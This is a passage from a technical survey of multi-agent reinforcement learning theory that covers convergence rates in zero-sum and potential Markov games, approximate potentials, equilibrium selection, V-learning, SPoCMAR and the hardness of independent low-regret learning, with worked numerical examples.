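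The equilibrium of matching pennies stays at 1/2 by symmetry, but in most games the bonus shifts the equilibrium, so the players must let τ shrink towards zero. In this example, the policies spiral inwards only if τ is more than about twice the learning rate, so the learning rate has to shrink too, which slows progress.

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used entropy to prove the first last-iterate rates for players who see only their own rewards and don't coordinate. Earlier entropy methods for Markov games required the players to tell each other how random their policies were. The error after t rounds is of order t^(−1/8) in matrix games and t^(−1/(9+ν)) in Markov games where play reaches every state quickly. ν can be any positive number, but a small ν makes the other factors in the bound very large.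 With ν = 0.1, the bound contains the twelfth power of the time needed to reach a state.

In *The Harder Path* (2026), Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved a lower bound of order t^(−1/4) on the root-mean-square error of the last iterate when players learn independently in matrix games. They later matched this bound with a different regulariser, the log barrier. Last-iterate convergence is harder to obtain than convergence of the average policies, which reach an error of order t^(−1/2).

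### ARTD step by step

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) achieved the t^(−1/4) rate in Markov games. In Cai and colleagues' method, the same value estimates both average out noise, which should happen quickly, and define the matrix games that the players are learning to play, which should change slowly. Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), separates these two tasks.

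1. **Local matrix games.** Both players keep an estimate w(s) of each state's normalised value, starting at 1/2. These estimates define a matrix game in each state with payoffs (1 − γ)r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′), as in Shapley's operator. The players never see the whole matrix, but each round gives them one noisy sample of an entry, Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′). They keep w fixed until play has visited every state at least once, so that every policy gets at least one update before its target changes.
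2. **Policy update.** The player turns Y − w(s) into a loss ℓ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its new policy u balances this loss against the log barrier −Σ ln u(i), which becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. To compute it, the player multiplies the reciprocal of the chosen action's probability by 1 + αℓ, divides all the reciprocals by 1 + αθ, and adds the same number to each so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here α is the learning rate and θ is the relative strength of the regularisation. A small minimum probability keeps every action in use.
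3. **Fast averaging.** A second table, z(s), moves a fraction κ of the way towards each new Y. It estimates what the current policies earn in the local game.
4. **Clipped value changes.** Once play has visited every state, w(s) moves towards z(s) by β times their difference, and never by more than βτ. A large error in z therefore cannot suddenly change the local games.
5. **Adaptive regularisation.** The players then reduce the temperature τ slightly. They reduce it more slowly if z and w are far apart in any state, which gives the value estimates time to catch up.

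The log barrier matters because each player must estimate the effect of an action from a single reward. The estimate involves dividing by the action's probability, so a rare action produces a very large estimate. Suppose a player has two actions, chooses the one with probability 0.1 and receives the best possible signal, ℓ = −1. With α = 0.1 and no regularisation, an ordinary gradient step would raise that probability to 0.6. The update in step 2 changes the reciprocal of the probability from 10 to 9 before the small correction, so the probability rises only to about 0.111.

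The rate depends on how quickly the temperature τ can fall. When τ is small, κ is proportional to θ², α to θ³ and β to θ⁴, and θ is proportional to τ once the values settle. The policies can then follow the slowly changing local games, and the averages can follow the policies. Each reduction lowers τ by a fraction of order τ⁴, so reaching a temperature τ takes about τ⁻⁴ passes through all the states. The players' error is proportional to τ, and therefore to t^(−1/4).

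In full, Zhang proves that with high probability, in every round t,

gap = Õ[ (A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4)) ]

Here A and B are the numbers of actions, L bounds the expected time to reach any state from any other, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, measured from the worst starting state and on the raw scale. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies here too, and no independent method can do substantially better as a function of t.

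### From rates to numbers of rounds

The table compares last-iterate rates for players who learn from their own rewards. It also includes a method that Zaiwei Chen and colleagues published in 2024, in which players repeatedly move towards smoothed best responses. The last column shows only the dependence on t, with every other factor set to 1.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Order of the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
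|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues | final policies, in expectation | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Cai and colleagues | every round, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | more than 10⁹ |
| ARTD | every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |

The 10,000 rounds for ARTD are not a realistic forecast. Solving the bound for t gives (A + B)⁴(L + 1)/((1 − γ)⁹ε⁴) rounds for a gap of ε, still without constants and logarithms. In a game like soccer, with five actions per player and γ = 0.9, L is at most 7,600 if each round has a 0.1 chance of restarting play on a random one of the 760 boards. The bound for a gap of 0.1 is then about 8 × 10²⁰ rounds. Actual learning may be much faster than this upper bound, but Zhang's main text contains no experiments that show how much faster.

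The bound on the number of rounds grows rapidly as γ approaches 1. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by a billion for the same raw error. The largest possible value is also ten times as large at γ = 0.99, but the bound still grows by a factor of 100,000 when the error is measured relative to that value.

The assumption about L is also strong, because it must hold for *every* pair of stationary policies, including foolish ones. Soccer without random restarts violates it, since the board never changes if both players always stand still. Any game with transitions like those of the keep-or-send game also violates it, because a player who always keeps the ball prevents play from reaching the other state. Even in games that satisfy the assumption, L is at least the number of states minus one, because under any pair of policies some state gets no more than an equal share of the visits.

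For games that violate the assumption, Cai and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, path convergence. In each state the players visit, the error is how far their current policies are from equilibrium in that state's matrix game, assuming that both play optimally afterwards. The average error falls like t^(−1/10). The guarantee gives little information about states the players rarely visit, and its bound on the number of rounds with an error above u contains the factor 1/(u⁹(1 − γ)¹⁶). For u = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 10²⁵.

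### Opponents who use a different method

The rates in the table assume that both players use the same algorithm. Zhang proves that if only one player runs ARTD and the opponent's policy converges to a stationary policy, the player's value approaches that of a best response, under the same assumption about L. In the long run, the player faces a single-player problem. Zhang gives no rate for this case, and the theorem does not apply to an opponent whose policy does not converge.

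Against such an opponent, a player can still aim for the value of the game. Cai and colleagues note that a player using their algorithm for general Markov games gets at least about this value in the long run, whatever the opponent does, because the algorithm builds on an earlier method called Nash V-learning. This guarantee is weaker than low regret, because a player who gets the value of the game may still miss easy gains against a weak opponent.

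### Networks of pairwise zero-sum games

Some of these ideas extend to more than two players. In a network game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour but must use the same action in all of them, and its reward is the sum of its rewards from those games. The network game is zero-sum if all the players' rewards always add up to zero. If such a game has only one state, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium, although different equilibria can give a player different payoffs.

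Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, studies the version with many states. Only players who are linked to everyone else can influence the next state, and their influences must combine as a weighted average. In each state and at each step, a player updates its policy by the rule

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 − ητ) × exp(η × action value)

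where η is the learning rate. The exponent 1 − ητ pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, as an entropy bonus would. The method also takes optimistic steps and keeps a slowly changing value estimate for every link in the network. With N players, H steps and at most A actions per player, the current policies are an ε-equilibrium after about N²H³ ln(A)/ε updates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In ten random games with three players, two states, two actions and five steps, the method reached about the same gaps as backward induction.

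The players in Ma's method know the model and reveal their policies to one another after every update, so they are not independent learners. The method also requires the game to have a last step. Finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in endless, discounted network games of this kind, although it is tractable with two players. Applied to a discounted game cut off after H steps, the method gives an approximate equilibrium that depends on the step number.

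In *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games*, Sayin (2023) shows that players in a network who see only the state and their own rewards converge to a near-equilibrium, if each player alone controls its own part of the state and rewards add up across these parts. The players use policies that repeat after a fixed number of steps. Part of the remaining error shrinks as this cycle gets longer, and the rest comes from the random actions that the players keep taking to explore.

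## Games in which separate policy improvement leads to equilibrium

When two players in a zero-sum game each follow their own gradient, they circle the equilibrium, so methods for these games add unequal learning rates, optimistic steps or a bonus for randomising. Markov potential games need none of these additions, because plain gradient ascent by each player separately leads to a Nash equilibrium, with any number of players.

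### One function for all the players

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ of the starting state and the joint policy changes by exactly what a deviating player gains. For every player i, every state s and every change from πᵢ to π′ᵢ,

Φ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The function Φ is called the potential. Each player's value equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies.

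In the simplest case, called a common-interest or team game, all players receive the same reward. Barakat notes that the shared value function is the potential in such games. Suppose two players repeatedly choose between A and B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If one player gains by changing its policy, the other gains the same amount.

The players' rewards can also differ. Suppose two drivers, Row and Column, each take a bridge or a tunnel every morning. The tunnel is worth 2 to each driver who takes it. The bridge is worth 3 to a driver who has it alone and 1 to each driver if they share it. Each cell gives Row's reward, Column's reward and the potential of the matrix game.

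| | Column takes the bridge | Column takes the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| **Row takes the bridge** | 1, 1; potential 4 | 3, 2; potential 5 |
| **Row takes the tunnel** | 2, 3; potential 5 | 2, 2; potential 4 |

If both are on the bridge and one moves to the tunnel, that driver gains 1 and the potential rises by 1. Any other move by one driver also changes that driver's reward and the potential by the same amount. Suppose the weather changes the rewards from day to day. The drivers cannot affect the weather, so the expected discounted number of visits to each state does not depend on their policies. The sum of the states' potentials, weighted by these numbers of visits, is therefore a potential for the whole Markov game.

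A Markov potential game can contain a state of pure competition. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players compete for a fixed total in one state. One step later, each receives what the other got, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both players therefore earn the same discounted total over the two steps, so their values do not conflict.

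Every Markov potential game has a deterministic stationary equilibrium. A joint policy that maximises the potential Φ, when play can start in any state, is an equilibrium because any player's gain from deviating would raise Φ above its maximum. If a player randomises, its policy can be replaced with a deterministic best response. This cannot lower Φ, so the new joint policy also maximises it. Repeating this for each player in turn gives a deterministic equilibrium.

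### A potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game may have no potential even if the matrix game in each state has one. The keep-or-send game is an example. Only one player has a choice in each state, so that player's reward serves as a potential for the state. But in the cycle of best responses, starting from state 1, the switching players gain 5, 0.86, 4 and 0, a total of 9.86. If the whole game had a potential, these gains would add up to zero, because the potential would be back at its original value after the last switch.

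Leonardos and colleagues isolate the cause with a game in which actions do not affect current rewards. One player gets 2 in state 0 and the other gets 2 in state 1. The state changes exactly when the players choose different actions. Each state trivially has a potential because its rewards are constant. But the players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state, so the game as a whole has no deterministic equilibrium and hence no potential.

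This failure can occur even without conflict between the players. The two farmers who share a canal both want it clear, and within one season a farmer's choice affects only whether that farmer gets 1 for resting, so each season's game has a potential. The table shows four policy changes that return the farmers to their original policies, with values calculated for play starting from a clear canal.

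| Farmer 1 works | Farmer 2 works | Next change | Gain to the farmer who changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | farmer 1 always works | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| always | never | farmer 2 works when the canal is clear | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| always | when clear | farmer 1 never works | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| never | when clear | farmer 2 never works | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The gains add up to −3, so the game has no potential. Farmer 1's policy affects how many seasons the canal stays clear, and therefore how often farmer 2 works. Over many seasons, a player can influence terms that it cannot influence within one.

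The problem does not arise if the players have identical rewards, or if there is a potential in every state and transitions do not depend on actions. In other games, it is hard to tell whether a potential exists.

### Why separate gradient steps reach an equilibrium

Suppose every player repeatedly takes a short step up its own gradient, then moves to the nearest valid policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach an approximate equilibrium if play can start in every state.

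1. By the definition of the potential, the gradient of Vᵢ with respect to player i's own probabilities equals the gradient of Φ. The players' separate steps therefore add up to one gradient step on Φ, although no player needs to know that Φ exists. Finding the nearest valid policy does not interfere, because it can be done for each player separately.
2. The gradient of Φ changes gradually. Between two joint policies a distance x apart, it changes by at most βx, where β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ for n players with at most A actions each. With a learning rate of 1/β, a step of length x raises Φ by at least βx²/2.
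3. Since Φ is bounded, it cannot keep rising by much, so some step must be very short. At that point no small change of policy raises Φ noticeably.
4. By gradient domination, no player can then gain much from a large change of its own policy either, so the joint policy is an approximate equilibrium.

Zero-sum games lack the first step, because there the players' gradients do not combine into the gradient of any one function.

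The number of steps needed for an ε-equilibrium is at most

16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

where S is the number of states, Φₘₐₓ is the largest value of the potential, and D measures how much more often some policy visits a state than play starts there. For a team game the size of Littman's soccer, with γ = 0.9, shared rewards between 0 and 1 and all 760 boards equally likely at the start, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps. It is polynomial, but no guide to actual running times.

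In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the corresponding bound for separate learners grows with the sum of the players' action counts. For a single learner who controls all the players, the bound for gradient ascent grows with the product of those counts. But in a team game, the single learner reaches the best joint policy, while separate learners are only guaranteed to reach some equilibrium.

### Learning from samples

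Players who don't know the game have to estimate their gradients. Leonardos and colleagues let each episode end with probability 1 − γ after every step, so that a player can estimate its gradient from its undiscounted total reward. Because rare actions make the estimates noisy, each player must keep a small probability of acting at random. Leonardos and colleagues prove a sample bound of order ε⁻⁶. *Gradient play in stochastic games* reaches the same order by having the players hold their policies fixed while each estimates its own single-player problem. This takes about ε⁻⁴ samples per update, and the players make about ε⁻² updates.

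Barakat and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed from order ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁵ by averaging over batches of episodes, and to ε⁻⁴ for players with a simulator they can start in any state with any joint action. With all other factors set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 samples respectively.

These methods require the players to agree on when to hold their policies fixed. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. Each player updates a table of action values from its own rewards and slowly shifts its policy towards the action that currently looks best. The action values change faster than the policies, the reverse of the order in the zero-sum method of Sayin and colleagues. The proof depends on this order because a policy update reliably raises the potential only when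 the action values are accurate.

The result gives no convergence rate, and it is weaker than convergence to equilibrium because it guarantees only that the potential ends up at least as high as at the worst approximate equilibrium. In the game with actions A and B, the worst equilibrium is the randomised one, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and expects 2/3 per round. Two players who each choose A with probability 0.6 expect 0.88, which satisfies the guarantee, yet either could gain another 0.32 per round by always choosing A. Maheshwari and colleagues need further assumptions about the potential and the set of equilibria to rule this out.

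### Approximate potentials

Exact potentials are rare when players influence the state, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows an error. A game is a Markov α-potential game if there is a function Ψ whose change matches a player's gain to within α whenever that player alone changes policy, and α is the smallest error for which such a function exists. A joint policy that maximises Ψ from every state is an α-equilibrium, because no deviation raises Ψ and a player's gain exceeds the change in Ψ by at most α.

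A team whose members also have private preferences is a simple case. Suppose each player's reward differs from the team's by at most κ, and let Ψ be the team's value. Each player's value then differs from Ψ by at most κ/(1 − γ), both before and after a deviation. The change in the deviating player's value therefore differs from the change in Ψ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), which bounds α.

In a Markov congestion game, N players share a set of resources, such as roads, and the reward from a resource depends on the state and on how many players use it. The potential of a single round is the sum of the rewards the players would receive on joining their resources one at a time. If six drivers use one road and four use another, a driver who switches to the second road removes the sixth term from the first road's sum and adds a fifth term to the second's. These terms are the rewards the driver gives up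 and receives, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the driver's reward.

Ψ is the expected discounted sum of these round-by-round potentials. It is inexact because traffic also affects the next state, for instance by wearing out a road. When a driver's choice changes the state, Ψ includes the effect on everyone, but the driver's own value includes only the effect on that driver. Guo and colleagues prove that

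α ≤ 2ζγSEΨₘₐₓ / (N(1 − γ))

where E is the number of resources and ζ limits how strongly usage affects the transition probabilities.

They conclude that the game approaches an exact potential game as N grows, but they also divide each player's reward by N. For example, with two roads, two states, γ = 0.9, road rewards of at most 1 before the division, and ζ = 0.01, the bound on α is 7.2/N. At this ζ, moving all the traffic from one road to the other changes the probability of any next state by at most 0.02. A driver's total discounted reward cannot exceed 10/N, so the bound is 72 percent of that limit for any number of drivers. The bound becomes informative when traffic has very little effect on the state, and having many drivers is not enough.

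Guo and colleagues analysed learners who know exact action values. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* covers players who see only the state and their own costs. With high probability, the average equilibrium gap falls like T^(−1/4) if the players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples. It falls like T^(−2/15) if they learn from one uninterrupted run, updating the policy for the current state after every step. With other factors set to 1, reaching an average gap of 0.1 requires a T of about 10,000 in the first case and 32 million in the second.

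These bounds omit the factor D, which enters the earlier bound squared and can be as large as 760 in the soccer-sized team game. However, they include error terms that more data cannot remove. These terms come from α, from any bias in the players' estimates, and from how far one player's action can shift the transition probabilities. The last term could be large in a game with few players, even when the potential is exact. The guarantees are tighter if Ψ is a discounted sum of per-state potentials, because α then enters only as one added term.

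*Decentralized Learning in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) also measures the mismatch, but per unit of policy change. Every finite Markov game has an approximate potential in this sense, because even the constant function 0 qualifies. Its error rate is at most rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)², where rₘₐₓ is the largest reward. The paper proves that independent learners end up at joint policies where the approximate potential is at least as high as its lowest value among approximate equilibria. Every joint policy meets that condition when the potential is constant, so the theorem is informative only for games with a closely matching potential.

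### Settling on the worse equilibrium

Players can still settle on a poor outcome in a game with an exact potential. In the game with actions A and B, a player who expects the other to choose A with probability p has an expected payoff of 2p from A and 1 − p from B, so B is better when p is below 1/3. If both players start with a probability of choosing A below 1/3, both become less likely to choose A, and they settle on B, where each gets half of what they would get if both chose A.

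If one player's probability of choosing A starts above 1/3 and the other's starts below, the outcome depends on the sum of the two probabilities. Let x be Row's probability and y be Column's. Row's gradient is proportional to 3y − 1 and Column's to 3x − 1, so the sum x + y moves away from 2/3 while the difference x − y shrinks. With small steps, the players reach A if x + y starts above 2/3 and B if it starts below. If all starting points are equally likely, they reach B with probability 2/9 (about 22 percent).

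More training does not help, because both players are already playing best responses at B. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that an equilibrium is a local maximum of the potential if every deviation from it makes the deviating player strictly worse off. Learners therefore return to such an equilibrium after a small disturbance. Fully randomised equilibria are saddle points, which learners leave after almost any disturbance.

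Maximising the potential in a common-interest game is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, and because there is no planner when players learn separately. A planner who knows the game can solve it as a Markov decision process over joint actions, and a deterministic solution is a product policy. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the potential's lack of concavity, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since a single player's value is not concave either.

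### Selecting the best equilibrium with one bit

Players can do without the planner if they communicate a little. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) divides learning into phases. In each phase, every player draws a deterministic stationary policy at random and follows it, apart from occasional random actions. The player uses its own rewards to estimate the value Uᵢ of this policy and the value of a best response. It then sends the others one bit, meaning either "content" or "discontent".

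A player who could gain more than its permitted tolerance by deviating is always discontent. Otherwise, if the aim is the highest total value, it reports being content with probability ξ^(Cᵢ − Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is the player's value, ξ is a number between 0 and 1, and Cᵢ is at least the largest possible Uᵢ. The chance that everyone is content is the product of these probabilities, so it rises with the players' total value and is zero if any player could gain too much by deviating. Each player counts how often everyone was content with each of its own policies, and at the end commits to the policy with the highest count.

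In the game with actions A and B, with normalised values, Cᵢ = 2 and ξ = 0.1, both players are certain to be content if both draw A. If both draw B, each is content with probability 0.1, so both are content with probability 0.01. If they draw different actions, at least one is discontent. Each pair of actions comes up in a quarter of the phases, so both players are content with A in 25 percent of phases and with B in 0.25 percent. Both soon commit to A, wherever they started.

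The method applies to any finite discounted Markov game, not only to potential games, and the players can also aim for other measures of welfare, such as the product of their values. The proof makes several assumptions:

- At least one deterministic approximate equilibrium exists, and exactly one has the highest welfare. The keep-or-send game has none unless the players tolerate a sizeable loss. With two equally good equilibria, each player might commit to its part of a different one, because the players count their own policies separately.
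- All players use the same ξ, and it is small enough for the best equilibrium to outweigh all the others together. Players with different values of ξ would maximise a differently weighted welfare.
- No joint policy is on the borderline of being an approximate equilibrium, and the phases are long enough for accurate value estimates.

Under these assumptions, the expected welfare lost over T steps is at most the sum of a constant, a term proportional to log T, and a term proportional to T times the probability of random actions during a phase. The last term grows linearly with T because the players evaluate their policies against opponents who sometimes act at random, and the best equilibrium in that setting may differ slightly from the best equilibrium without random actions.

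Kiremitci and colleagues tested the method with three players, three states and three actions each. After a million exploration phases of 250 steps, the players' preferred policies came close to the welfare of the best equilibrium. The game has only 19,683 deterministic joint policies, so each came up about 50 times, which makes the method close to an exhaustive search. The proof requires more than ten billion phases for a game of this size. In a game as large as soccer, random draws would almost certainly never produce the best equilibrium.

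## Many players learning from samples

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general-sum games, so learning methods for many players usually aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Backward induction finds a time-dependent CCE in polynomial time when the game is known and small enough to write down. Learning the game from samples is harder because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, and each player's data depend on what the others are learning.

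### The size of the joint action table

For ten players with five actions each, a Nash-Q or correlated-Q table has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries per state, although the players have only 50 actions in total. With 100 states, there are nearly a billion combinations of state and joint action to try, and an eleventh player would multiply that number by five.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this growth the "curse of multiagents". The best earlier method for general-sum games, by Qinghua Liu and colleagues, uses a central program to estimate the whole game. It needs about H⁴S²A₁A₂…Aₘ/ε² episodes to find an ε-CCE, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and Aᵢ is the number of player i's actions.

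But a player doesn't need the whole table to choose well, since against fixed opponents it only has to compare its own five actions in each state.

### V-learning

In V-learning, each player estimates the value of each state at each step, but not of each joint action. It also runs a bandit learner in each state at each step. A bandit learner is a low-regret rule for a player who sees only the reward of the action it took. All players follow the same procedure separately:

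1. Before the first episode, the player sets its value estimate V(s, h) to H + 1 − h, the most it could earn from step h onwards if rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. In state s at step h, it draws an action from the bandit learner for that state and step. It receives a reward r and sees the next state s′.
3. It moves V(s, h) a fraction of the way towards r + V(s′, h + 1) plus a small bonus, and never lets the estimate exceed H + 1 − h. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate.
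4. It reports r + V(s′, h + 1) to the bandit learner as the payoff of the action, so the learner takes future rewards into account.

On the t-th visit, the fraction in step 3 is (H + 1)/(H + t). For H = 10 this is 0.1 on the hundredth visit, whereas an ordinary average would use 0.01. The larger fraction helps the player forget its early estimates of later states, which are much too high. The high starting values also lead the players to explore, so the method does not require every policy to reach every state.

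Jin and colleagues prove that the players find an ε-CCE after about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The number of players appears only in logarithmic factors. The players can also reach a correlated equilibrium if they use bandit learners with low regret relative to rules such as "wait whenever I parked", but this takes about A times as many episodes. In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in about as many episodes as it takes to find a CCE.

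### A shared draw from the training history

To play the CCE that V-learning produces, the players first draw a past episode at random, rather than using their policies from the last episode. At each step, they draw one of the visits made to the current state at that same step in episodes up to the drawn one. Each player uses the action probabilities it had on that visit, and the episode of that visit replaces the drawn episode for the next step.

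All players must draw the same visit. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing took turns during training, with Row going on odd visits and Column on even ones. If they draw the same visit, exactly one goes, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5, as with the traffic light. If they draw independently, each goes half the time, they collide with probability 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of −6 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = −0.75.

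The players can learn without shared randomness and need it only to play the resulting policy. However, this policy is complicated because the players' actions in a state depend on which visits they drew at earlier steps, not only on the state and the step number.

### SPoCMAR

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium* includes SPoCMAR (Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax), an algorithm that learns a simpler kind of CCE, in which the joint action probabilities depend only on the state and the step. SPoCMAR works in stages and keeps a list of well-explored pairs of a state and a step. For each pair, it stores a joint policy that reaches that pair reasonably often.

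1. The players start with the last step, H, and work backwards. To learn about step h, they follow each stored policy up to step h − 1, then let new bandit learners choose the actions at step h. They also do this with uniformly random play in place of a stored policy.
2. If a pair is well explored, the bandit learners receive the reward plus the value estimated for the next state. If it is not, they receive the largest possible total, as in R-Max.
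3. For each state, the players record the joint actions they took at step h. The new policy for that state and step picks one of these records at random.
4. After working back to step 1, the players have a complete joint policy. They run it many times to see which pairs it reaches. If it often reaches an unexplored pair, they add the pair to the list, store the policy and begin another stage. Otherwise they stop and keep this policy.

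Each stage except the last adds at least one pair, so there are at most HS + 1 stages. When the players stop, the final policy rarely reaches unexplored pairs, so the inflated values there hardly affect what the players earn by following it. The inflated values can only make deviating look better than it is, so if no player can gain much by deviating with them, no player can gain much in the real game.

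The players finish learning step h + 1 before they start on step h, so the value of each next state stays fixed while the bandit learners at step h adjust. The policy therefore depends only on state and step. In V-learning, the players learn all steps at once, so each policy recorded at step h must be paired with the policies they were using at later steps when it was recorded.

The disadvantage of the method in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* is that the players need shared randomness during learning as well. Whenever they follow a stored policy, they must all draw the same record at every step. They can do this without communicating if they all see the same random bits, since each player only has to repeat its own action from the record.

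The next table compares the bounds for ten players with five actions each, S = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of the bound | Episodes in this example | Joint policy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | H⁴S²A₁A₂…Aₘ/ε² | 10¹⁷ | state and step |
| V-learning | H⁵SA/ε² | 5 × 10⁹ | state, step and earlier draws |
| SPoCMAR | H¹⁰S³A/ε³ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | state and step |

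Every method needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case, which is 5 × 10⁷ here. V-learning is within a factor of H² of that limit. SPoCMAR's bound is higher here than that of the method with the full joint table, and would be lower only with 14 or more players.

For a discounted game, the players can cut play off after H steps, and SPoCMAR then needs about S³A/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³) episodes on the normalised scale. Its guarantee holds on average over the starting states. A CCE from every state is impossible to learn in this setting, because no learner can find out what to do in a state that play hardly ever reaches.

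### Regret when the others are learning too

V-learning and SPoCMAR find a policy to use after training, but neither guarantees low regret during training. In a matrix game, simple rules such as multiplicative weights have low regret during training and also produce a policy to use afterward, because the average of low-regret play is a CCE.

What regret should mean in a Markov game is unclear. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a different policy would have changed the data from which the other players learned. Suppose the keep-or-send game starts with player 1, who always keeps the ball. Player 2 never has the ball and learns nothing about what to do with it. If player 1 had sent the ball, player 2 would have started to learn, and player 1's rewards would have depended on how fast player 2 learned and what it tried first, which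 the record of play does not show.

Regret has a workable definition when play is divided into separate episodes and each player fixes its policy at the start of each one. A player's regret is what the best single policy would have earned against the policies the others used in each episode, minus what the player earned. Like ordinary regret in matrix games, this definition ignores how the others would have responded in later episodes. If every player's regret is small, drawing a past episode at random and having all players follow their policies from it gives an approximate CCE, as in a matrix game.

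### Why low regret is hard to reach

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm gives every player low regret in this sense when all players run it independently, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This holds even if the players know the game and there are only a small constant number of them. If they don't know the game, the number of episodes they need can grow exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

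The proof turns low regret into a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. Suppose each episode consists of H rounds of a matrix game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and the players have low regret after T episodes. One of the T episodes is then drawn, and the players follow their policies from it. A player that knows all T sets of policies, but not which one was drawn, can still predict the others' next actions. It starts with equal weight on each set and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees the others act.

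The player's expected prediction loss over the whole episode is at most ln T. With T = 1,000,000 training episodes and H = 1,000 rounds, this is about 13.8 in total, or 0.014 per round. Its predicted probabilities are off by at most about 0.08 in a typical round, and by less in a longer game. In most rounds, the player can therefore predict closely how the others randomise, and because its regret is low, it still could not gain much by playing its best response. Since the players randomise independently in each round, their mixed strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium. The published proof uses an extra player to make these predictions.

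The argument requires T to be much smaller than exponential in H. It does not apply to V-learning and SPoCMAR because their players make a new shared draw at every step. With T records for each step, there are up to Tᴴ combinations, and the actions at earlier steps give little information about the next draw.

The hardness result also holds when a single program controls all the players and knows the game. It is still hard for that program to find a short list of product policies whose random mixture is a CCE. Any low-regret learning run produces such a list, which Foster and colleagues call a sparse CCE.

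### A method for fully independent players

In September 2026, Asrın Efe Yorulmaz, Uğur Aydın and Tamer Başar published *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, which gives a method for reaching a CCE in any finite-horizon general-sum game without shared randomness or communication. Every player makes optimistic updates in each state, like those used in zero-sum games, but with a learning rate that depends on the step of the episode. After T episodes, the rate at step h of H is proportional to T to the power −(3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1), so the players change their behaviour slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones.

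The different speeds address the main obstacle to low regret. The loss from a mistake at step h depends on how often a deviating player would reach each state at that step, and those frequencies change whenever the other players change their behaviour earlier in the episode. If behaviour at the early steps changes slowly, the frequencies stay nearly constant while behaviour at the later steps adjusts, and the usual regret argument applies in each state.

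The average regret, and therefore the error in the CCE, is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). For H = 10 this is T^(−3/31). To reach an error of 0.1 with a constant of 1, the players need

T = 10^(31/3) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

With this T, learning at each step is a tenth as fast as at the next, so learning at the first step is a billionth as fast as at the last. The actual constant is above 26,000 even for two players with two actions each, and it is also raised to the power 31/3, which raises the bound to more than 10⁵⁶ episodes.

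These figures assume that after each episode, every player learns its exact action values in all states. Players who see only their own rewards instead estimate these values by repeating the same policies for a block of episodes. They also have to keep exploring, and their exploration has to reach every state with at least some minimum probability. Estimating the values this way multiplies the number of episodes by a further polynomial factor.

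In a discounted game, H is the number of steps before the cutoff, and for a fixed γ it grows only like log(1/ε). The number of episodes is then about 1/ε to a power proportional to log(1/ε), which is quasipolynomial. For γ = 0.5 and an error of 0.1 on the raw scale, 6 steps are enough, and the bound with a constant of 1 is about 1.7 × 10⁸ episodes. For an error of 0.01, H rises to 9 and the bound to about 3 × 10²¹ episodes. At γ = 0.9, even an error of 0.1 requires 51 steps, and the bound is about 6 × 10⁶⁶ episodes.

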